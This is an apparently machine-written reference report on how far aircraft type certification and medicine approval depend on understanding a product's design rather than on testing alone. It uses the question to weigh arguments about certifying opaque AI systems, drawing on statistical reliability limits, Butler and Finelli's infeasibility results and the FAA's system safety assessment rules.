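# How much aviation and pharmaceutical certification depends on understanding the design

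## The claim that aircraft and medicines are trusted by testing alone

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the law's requirements. An airliner cannot carry passengers, and a company cannot sell a new medicine, without it. In aviation the certification is called a type certificate, and in medicine a marketing approval. Most people board planes and take medicines with little hesitation, so people debating how to control artificial intelligence often look to the two industries for a precedent.

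One such argument concerns AI systems that nobody can fully explain. A trained large neural network has billions of numerical settings, and its developers cannot trace in detail how those settings produce a given answer. Critics conclude that such systems should not be used for serious work. Defenders answer that society already accepts aircraft and medicines on their test results and should accept AI systems the same way. They propose to rely on black-box testing, which means judging a product only by its outputs for given inputs.

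The strongest version of the argument is that regulators approve medicines without knowing how they work, because trials in patients have shown that they do more good than harm. Likewise, aircraft became safe over decades as people built them, flew them, investigated the crashes and fixed what had failed, without waiting for a complete theory. In medicine, theory also has a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, anyone who takes an antidepressant but refuses an equally well-tested AI system is applying a double standard. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophy paper on machine learning in medicine, calls this a consistency argument, meaning that the same standards of evidence should apply to a model as to any other medical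 intervention.

### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known version of this claim for medicine in 2019. As Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, London argues that drug research links a substance to a benefit by association, uses little theory, and often leaves the mechanism unknown, and that the same is true of machine learning. Medicine deals with this through randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the alternative, so he argues that machine learning could use something similar.

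Ratti and Zuchowski like the comparison but think it supports less than it seems to. The fact that a trial is associational, untheoretical and opaque does not imply that it will give reliable answers; decades of practice have shown that trials do so for drugs. On this reading, AI developers can take a research strategy from medicine, a kind of checking process to try to build, but the comparison does not justify trusting the tests they already have.

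Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One reply to London's argument that they report is that a drug's trial results usually hold in ordinary care, while a model's results may not hold even at another hospital in the same city.

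*Data over dialogue* (2025) collects several examples that support London's side. It takes electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression from the physician Eric Topol, and adds aspirin, lithium, penicillin, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and SSRI antidepressants. They are not equally good evidence about certification. Electroconvulsive therapy isn't a medicine. Aspirin dates from 1897, four decades before US law first required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, so its history is better evidence of what doctors will prescribe than of what a regulator will certify. Lithium and the SSRIs went through modern approval, so they support the argument better.

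So did modafinil, the wakefulness drug sold as Provigil, which is the example of Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard. Under the heading "Mechanism of Action", its package insert has this sentence: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Zittrain's name for what builds up when people find "answers first, explanations later" is intellectual debt. Sometimes science repays it, as with aspirin, whose explanation he dates to 1995. (John Vane had worked out a large part of it by 1971, so "explained" is a matter of degree.)

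Zittrain describes this practice to warn about it. He grants that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he argues that without a theory, people cannot tell how a product will behave in unusual conditions. He cites MIT students who imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat until Google's image classifier identified it with full confidence as guacamole. He adds that the number of tests needed to catch dangerous drug combinations grows exponentially with the number of drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors and patients discover many of those combinations after the drugs are on sale. His facts support the first premise of the testing-alone argument, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

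For the claim about aircraft, people usually cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he attributed the safety of airliners to "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" and expected AI to follow the same course. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. At a conference in July 2025, he went further and said that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner is to blow up (transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world and AI is barely regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs careful testing and official authorisation, and that chatbots don't need this because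 the harm they can do is small.

LeCun's comparison of AI to turbojets supports patience and gradual refinement, but it doesn't support trusting a product on testing alone. He told TIME that explaining how engineers made turbojets safe would take "really, really complicated mechanical engineering" and thermodynamics, which means knowing a great deal about the inside of the engine. The AI he expects to be safe is also a future kind with guardrails built in, safe "by construction".

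Summaries written for AI policy may encourage the belief that aircraft and medicines are trusted by testing alone. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict testing before deployment. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* reduces the drug regulator's task to judging whether the drug works against an agreed end point, and describes that as comparatively straightforward next to AI. Neither organisation claims that certification depends only on testing, but a reader who knew the two industries only from such descriptions could easily think so.

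Some regulators have drawn the comparison too. Pink Sheet's *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem* covers a 2024 meeting on drug development where officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed opaque AI. Tala Fakhouri, who led AI policy in the agency's drug centre, rejected the idea that models have to be explainable. She said the agency cares more about transparency, such as what data went into training and why the developers chose their technique. An official in the audience brought up SSRI antidepressants. It is well established that these drugs block the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but she said "We have no clue" how that relieves depression. She also said, however, that people typically don't work with models they do not understand at all.

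Her colleagues were more guarded. Hussein Ezzeldin, of the FDA's centre for biologics (vaccines, antibodies and other products from living sources), said that an opaque model offered as the only evidence would be "a hard pill to swallow", though agreement between its output and existing data would count as some validation. Hilary Marston, the agency's chief medical officer, saw a practical problem: FDA reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application, and a black box may not let them. Her concern is the subject of Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*

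These officials were all talking about AI as a tool that companies use to develop a drug or produce evidence about it. The drug itself still goes through the whole review. Their remarks do not settle whether the FDA, or anyone else, should certify an opaque AI system as the product.

### What the two certificates are

A type certificate is an aviation authority's finding that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the airworthiness rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in the European Union. Under US rules, the design includes the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the product, in enough detail for inspectors to compare later aircraft with the design.

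Besides the type certificate, the manufacturer needs an approval to build the aircraft in series, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. The authority issues the airworthiness certificate when the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. It accepts a flight-control computer and its software as part of the aircraft, without a separate type certificate.

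A marketing approval allows a company to sell a medicine for stated uses, with a label the regulator has agreed to. The FDA grants it in the United States. In the European Union, the European Commission grants it for most new kinds of medicine, on the scientific advice of the European Medicines Agency, and national authorities handle many of the rest. The regulator looks at whether the medicine works, whether it is safe enough for its purpose, and whether the company can make it to the same quality every time. People outside the industry tend to forget the last condition. In the US, doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company may not advertise it for those uses.

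### Four things that "understanding the design" can mean

This report distinguishes four kinds of design understanding, meaning knowledge of a product beyond its test results. The claim that nobody understands how a medicine works is usually true of one kind and false of several others.

Product identity means knowing exactly what the regulator is certifying, including its composition or configuration and how it is made. For an aircraft system this includes the part numbers and exact software version, and for a medicine it includes the molecule, the permitted impurities and the manufacturing process. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, accepts that researchers can show a treatment works without fully knowing how, but notes that drugs typically have a stable and well-defined composition, whereas AI systems change over time and with their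 setting. Knowledge of a product's identity can even replace tests. Biosimilars are near copies of complex biologic medicines, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes cases where laboratory comparison with the original is so detailed that another trial in patients adds little.

Traceable function means knowing which requirement each part of the design serves, and that no part is there without a reason. Developers of critical flight software link the code to written requirements and have to account for any code that doesn't trace to one. The requirement for medicines is narrower. A company states the purpose of each inactive ingredient in a tablet, such as magnesium stearate, which keeps the powder from sticking to the press, but it does not have to give a purpose for every atom of the active molecule.

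Failure knowledge is knowing how the product could cause harm and what prevents or limits that harm. Aircraft designers know that fragments of a burst engine can cut hydraulic lines, so they run separate circuits along separate routes. Doctors know that the liver turns part of each dose of acetaminophen, one of the world's most common medicines, into a toxic by-product. They also know that an overdose exhausts the liver's means of neutralising it, and that acetylcysteine, given in time, prevents the damage. Scientists understand this poisoning better than they understand how acetaminophen relieves pain, which is still partly unclear.

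A product's working mechanism is the reason it has its intended effect. Engineers can calculate roughly how much lift a wing will give from its shape and speed. Pharmacologists know only the first step in how SSRIs work. Nearly every example in the testing-alone argument is about knowledge of the working mechanism.

### The removal test

To judge how much a certificate depends on each kind of knowledge, one can ask whether the regulator could still issue the certificate if the applicant removed that knowledge from the application. This removal test was devised for this reference, and no regulator uses it.

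The approval of modafinil depends on knowing what the drug is, but not on knowing how it works. The FDA approved it even though the company never had an explanation of how it keeps people awake. Without a description of the molecule and how the company makes it, however, the FDA could not have approved the drug on the same trial results, because it could not have told whether the tablets in the pharmacy contained what the volunteers had taken.

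The test measures only what certification requires. Other knowledge may still have helped chemists find the drug, or may help a doctor use it well. The result also depends on what other evidence is in the file. A biosimilar may not need a large patient trial because the file includes a laboratory comparison, but without that comparison the trial would matter again.

The removal test also answers only one of the three questions that the testing-alone argument conflates, which is whether the certificate depends on understanding the product. The other two are whether anyone understands the product and whether the regulator has to.

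Who understands a design and whether its approval depends on that understanding are separate questions. LeCun remarked that nobody would follow an explanation of how turbojets became safe. That is surely true of most passengers, but the manufacturer's engineers follow it very well. The regulator's own staff may be somewhere in between. The FAA delegates many of its technical findings to engineers on the manufacturer's payroll who act on its behalf, so a type certificate can depend on an analysis that no FAA employee has worked through line by line. By contrast, a drug company may have designed a molecule to fit one known protein and understand its action thoroughly, even though the drug would have been approved without that knowledge.

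## What testing can show without knowledge of the design

Without knowing a product's design, a regulator could certify only what tests can prove by themselves. Suppose testers know only that a product has completed n trials without a failure. They can't tell whether it will never fail or just fails too rarely for them to have seen it yet, but they can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

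### The 3/n limit

Let p be the probability that the product fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally set this probability to 5% and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. This is why Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for about 4,600 demands without a failure before anyone claims that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

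Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means a product worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean the product is 95% likely to be better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe about the product before the tests.

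Suppose 3,000 patients take a new medicine in trials and none suffers liver failure. The upper limit on the risk is then 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the medicine, 1,000 could suffer liver failure without the trials having been unusually unlucky. This limit also depends on investigators recognizing even a single case as caused by the medicine. Some older patients will have heart attacks in any large trial, so investigators could easily miss a few more caused by the medicine.

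Small samples detect much less. A manufacturer can check whether a batch of injections is sterile by taking 20 vials and seeing whether microbes grow in them. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, all 20 vials will be clean with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the test has only an 18% chance of detecting the problem. Even a batch with 10% contaminated vials would pass about one time in eight. To have a 95% chance of detecting the 1% contamination, the manufacturer would have to use up about 300 vials in testing.

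The target rate for catastrophic failures in aircraft systems is about one per billion flight hours, based on the aim that no such failure should happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand copies.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

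The classic treatment of the aviation case is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). Software doesn't wear out, but a program with a design fault fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault. It can be given a failure rate because no one knows in advance when such an input will arrive. Butler and Finelli treat the program as a black box and each input as a trial with the same probability p of failure. A program that receives K inputs an hour for t hours fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or roughly Ktp when Ktp is small.

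Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli say these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. One failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a respectable test would take even longer. The example is ten times stricter than the ordinary target per flight hour, but dividing these times by ten doesn't change the conclusion.

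In practice, programmers fix a program when it fails and then test it again. Reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied these models to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These predictions assume that a trend seen in fairly unreliable programs continues as the failure probability falls by many more orders of magnitude, which nobody can check.

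*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

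The last repair may also have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. According to Littlewood, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only its failure-free running since the repair, so the tester can again claim only the 3/n bound, with n starting from zero at the repair. Having several teams write versions of the program that vote on the output doesn't solve the problem either, because the versions' failures tend to coincide.

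Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing under the same requirement. A system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years, one a day about 16 months, and one a month 16 days. They consider these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer and someone has to check the answers. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

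Emergency shutdown systems are better candidates for testing, because they act only when something has gone wrong. After licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, engineers put its protection software through about 46,000 simulated demands. By Littlewood's arithmetic, that many tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Testing succeeded here, but at a level of reliability far below what an aircraft's flight-control system must meet.

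### What even a modest claim needs

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, don't accept any fixed number. They point out that the limit depends on the system, and that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is faithful and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer.

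In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out what a statistical claim requires, even for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Testers have to draw the tests at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations the product will meet in real use, weighted by how often each occurs. Running the product "randomly" is not enough. Some person or program has to judge every result correctly, since a failure that nobody recognises counts as a success. The future also has to resemble the past.

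Black-box testing alone can't establish that last condition, which its statistics depend on. For example, a program with a counter that overflows after eight months of continuous running would pass every six-month test. Bloomfield and Rushby say that to rule out such faults, engineers have to analyse the software, the system around it and the test equipment.

The 3/n formula also assumes that test results are independent, but inputs that cause failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic. In the extreme case of their model, every result repeats the first one, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one, though real tests are nowhere near that dependent.

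Software test results are also hard to generalise from one situation to the next. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, an engineer can be confident that it will hold a 39-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), note that engineers usually can't make such inferences about digital systems, even between similar settings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much clean driving in one setting should count in another that is probably no riskier. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting give 84% confidence that the vehicle meets the target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to 90%, and further scenarios from the old setting add almost nothing.

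### How knowledge of the design changes the calculation

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what testers who know only a product's test results should expect next. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. The probability drops below 95% after only about 53 more hours.

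Engineers who have examined the design can do better. They may have checked the requirements, traced the code to them and reviewed the logic, and concluded that the software probably has no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how this enters the sum. Let P be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and q the probability that it fails on a given demand if it is not. The chance of surviving n demands is then

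P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but P stays the same. If P is 0.95, the software has at least a 95% chance of never failing. Tests can't provide such a lower bound, because they cover only a finite number of demands.

Nobody knows q, of course. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by assuming the worst value that fits what the assessor is willing to state. After a clean test, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the period ahead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs in order to be 95% confident about the future:

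| Clean operation predicted, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, assessors who are 95% confident in the design and then see n hours without failure can expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, they would have only an even chance of n more.

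Nearly all of the tenfold gain comes from examining the design. With 95% prior confidence, the test raises the worst-case chance of 10n more clean hours only from 95% to about 96%. It helps more with the near future, raising the chance of n more clean hours to about 99%. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction far beyond past experience has to rest mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

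They also give an example from self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality. If it already had 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than one death per 100 million miles, it would need only 69 million, a quarter as many. The reduction depends on that very strong prior belief.

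### Bootstrapping and its critics

Even if testing can support confidence in ten times as many hours of service as were tested, that falls well short of a billion hours. Rushby and colleagues estimate that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification may provide about 1,000. They argue that confidence in the whole lifetime isn't needed on the first day. In a process called bootstrapping, a small fleet needs confidence only for its first few months, and if those months go well, they become evidence for the next few months with a larger fleet. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year of service needs 100,000 hours without failure, and 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that when assessors also have confidence in the design.

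Under the assumptions of Bishop and colleagues, one clean year with a fleet of constant size can support confidence in the next five years. If the manufacturer adds aircraft or cars at a steady rate from the start, the same confidence covers only about a year and a half, because the larger fleet reaches the predicted number of hours sooner.

Bootstrapping also relies on the assumption that the future will be like the past. A software update, a new route or a newly discovered security hole can make that assumption false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using safe operation before an update as evidence about the updated software, but one of them works only if the assessor has grounds to believe that the update made the software better.

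Justifying a prior confidence of 93% or 95% is harder. One possible source is the developer's record. Under the formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, n successes in n projects give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the extreme reliability target, which takes a very long time in service to establish. Careful engineering has also not always prevented serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Littlewood grants, however, that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out the claims their makers made in advance. Rushby and colleagues proposed research that would ask certifiers for their own estimates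 and count how many approved systems had never failed. Bishop and colleagues note that Western aviation regulators don't require a probability calculation about design faults.

The simplest form of the argument, which starts from confidence that the software has no faults, isn't available for software trained on data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts a simple protection program, which might be free of faults, with driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning and can't be expected to be. Assessors can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is low. Bishop and colleagues give the example of 80% confidence that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. This supports a prediction, at 90% confidence, that the car will drive without an accident for three times as far as it already has. The prediction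 works only during early trials, because a car with a low failure rate will still fail eventually.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, is the best-known critic of bootstrapping. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he objects to it when it relies only on tests and accumulated miles, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. But in his own summary of a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he says that "probably perfect" arguments also expose road users to undue risk, and he makes the same complaint about releasing updates in phases. He wants companies to bootstrap on the safety case, meaning the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe, instead of on testing.

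Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the first users bear more risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethically acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable and failure-free operation then lowers the estimated risk further. This argument is fair for a flight-control program that engineers have examined line by line. It is much weaker for a driverless car whose makers can't justify confidence that the initial risk is tolerable, because the people on the road in the first year would then be providing the missing evidence.

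## Aircraft systems: tracing how a failure could cause an accident

When an airliner design has hardly flown, confidence in its systems comes largely from a safety assessment, in which engineers start from the accident they want to prevent and work back to the parts whose failure could cause it. The legal basis in the United States is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules (14 CFR), which applies to most equipment on a large aircraft, from flight controls to coffee makers. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the section to its current text and brought it closer to the European version.

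The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers guidance on complying. It recognises two industry standards from SAE International, an engineering society: ARP4754, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. The current editions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, came out in December 2023.

Automatic nose-down trim is a good example to follow through the process. An electric motor tilts an airliner's stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to hold the nose up or down. On some aircraft, a computer can also run the motor to push the nose down when a sensor indicates that the aircraft is close to stalling. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the pilots may not be strong enough to pull the nose back up.

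### Listing the failures and grading them

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, a list of the ways each function could go wrong. The automatic trim, for example, could fail to act when the pilots need it, act when they don't, keep running when it should stop, or move the tail the wrong way, each with or without a cockpit warning. Engineers can write most of this list before anyone has chosen a sensor or a computer, because they need to know what the function does but not how the system will be built.

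Once there is a design, a single sensor may feed the trim computer, the airspeed display and the stall warning, so its failure would affect all three. The FAA warns that failures graded minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Nobody can find those combinations without knowing how the parts are connected.

The engineers then grade each item on the list, which the FAA calls a failure condition, by its worst effects. The grade determines how often it may happen:

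| Severity | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ |
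| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹, and never from a single failure |

Runaway trim may be graded as only a major failure if the pilots can stop it within a few seconds, but it is catastrophic if they can't. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on the crew's response when the crew can recognise the failure and deal with it without exceptional skill, exceptional strength or too much work. It does not think anyone can usefully put a probability on crew error, so the analysis assumes either that the crew will respond correctly or that they won't. That assumption is one of the most consequential in the file.

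### Where one in a billion comes from

Under the 2024 rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives a numerical limit from this. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten failure conditions that could destroy the aircraft, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in 10⁷ hours, each can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹, per hour.

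The figure's actual origin is similar. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such accidents. It was impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the risks, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

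Rushby notes that production runs now reach the thousands and that aircraft fly more hours and stay in service longer, yet the limit is still 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If an aircraft type had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew 100 million hours would have ten accidents from them. The FAA answers that 10⁻⁹ is an aid to engineering judgement and was never a target for the accident rate, and that the safety achieved with it in service has been acceptable. It also doesn't accept the number alone, and will reject a design that meets 10⁻⁹ on paper if experience shows that the failure can occur.

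The ban on catastrophic single failures applies no matter how reliable a part is. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. The ban excludes some single failures that other regulations cover, such as certain brake faults and bursting engine rotors. The FAA may also accept a failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare operating or environmental conditions, or one so implausible that any experienced person would rule it out. However, it forbids using probabilities to argue that a failure is implausible.

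In aviation, the removal test gives its clearest result when applied to this ban. Someone could test a sealed trim computer for a century without learning whether one broken wire inside would put the aircraft into a dive. To show that no single failure can cause a dive, the manufacturer has to know what the parts are and what happens when each one fails.

Until 2024 the regulation required manufacturers to show compliance by analysis, supported by tests where necessary. The revision that year moved this requirement into guidance, and the FAA will consider other methods. But the required results have not changed, and flight tests alone could not establish either of them.

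### The fault tree

Engineers draw a fault tree to find out whether a design meets its target. They put the event they fear at the top, here a nose-down runaway that the crew cannot stop, and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures is enough, they can add the probabilities to get an approximate total, but if two failures have to happen together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

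Suppose the automatic trim has two channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and the motor runs only when both command it to. Each channel sends a false nose-down command about once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both do so during a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, one-tenth of the target.

If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other channel fail, such as ice on both sensors, the probability of a shared failure is 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷. This is a thousand times the first answer and a hundred times the limit, even though each channel is as reliable as before. To meet the limit, the channels could share no more than about one failure in 10,000.

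Requiring the channels to agree also lets either one disable the function, which raises the probability of losing it to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If that loss is only a major failure, the design still passes, because the FAA accepts probabilities up to twice the limit at this level.

The calculation also assumes that both channels were working at take-off. One of them might have been stuck unnoticed for weeks, commanding nose-down trim that the other channel blocked. Earlier rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying a design in which a failure could stay hidden like this, even if one more failure could then cause a catastrophe. For such designs, the 2024 revision requires the manufacturer to show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once the hidden failure has happened, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.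 The 10⁻⁹ target still applies. If each channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that the first has already failed unnoticed can be at most 10⁻⁴, so it would need a check about every ten flight hours.

### Independence is a claim about the design

By the 3/n rule, testers would have to see about 30,000 channel failures, none of them shared, to show that the channels share fewer than one failure in 10,000. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, this would take three billion hours of running, as long as testing the 10⁻⁹ target directly. Splitting the system into channels therefore reduces the testing needed only if the channels are assumed to fail independently.

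Engineers therefore look for shared causes in the design. In a zonal analysis, they check each compartment of the aircraft for equipment whose failure could damage its neighbours. They also study outside events that could disable both channels at once, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or leaking fluid. A common mode analysis covers errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance. For example, a mechanic might calibrate both sensors with the same faulty tool, making both readings wrong. If the manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the whole set as a single failure, and the ban applies.

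The argument that failures are independent can be convincing for hardware, because two computers in separate boxes, with separate power supplies and good shielding, are unlikely to wear out at the same moment. But a mistake in a program is present in every copy. Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write their own versions of the program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs.

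John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The teams worked separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, and six never did. But on 1,255 inputs two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. Separate teams had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Supporters of the technique objected that stricter development rules would have made the versions more diverse. Voting still helped in this experiment, but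 by much less than the multiplication rule implied.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how much the estimated failure rate depends on assuming that versions fail independently. Suppose three versions vote once a second and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². Experiments can't replace the assumption, because the system can't be safer than the pair of versions most likely to fail together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show the same for every pair, which would take longer than anyone can test. Butler and Finelli took the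 multiversion experiments as support for their conclusion that independence can't simply be assumed.

### From severity to development rigour

Fault trees contain failure rates for sensors, relays and motors, but a mistake in the requirements or the code has no equivalent rate. The FAA says exhaustive testing once caught such mistakes and still may in simple systems. In an integrated system, such testing may be impossible because nobody can list all the states, or impractical because it would take too many tests.

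The industry instead uses the design assurance level (DAL), a grade for how rigorously a company must develop and check a function, its software and its electronics. The level depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The two SAE standards allow some lower levels where the design has independent protection. If two independent functions would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. For software, a higher level requires more evidence that the code meets its requirements. Rushby points out that this is odd because the targets are failure rates, and evidence of correctness doesn't by itself give a rate.

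Some systems get less scrutiny. For in-flight entertainment, a manufacturer mainly has to show that the system can't disturb anything important. For a major failure, a good service record with similar equipment is usually enough. Even a catastrophic failure may need only engineering judgement if the installation is simple and conventional. These cases are the closest 25.1309 comes to relying on a track record, but the record counts only if the new system resembles the old one. For a complex system whose failure could be catastrophic, showing that resemblance typically requires access to all the old system's design data.

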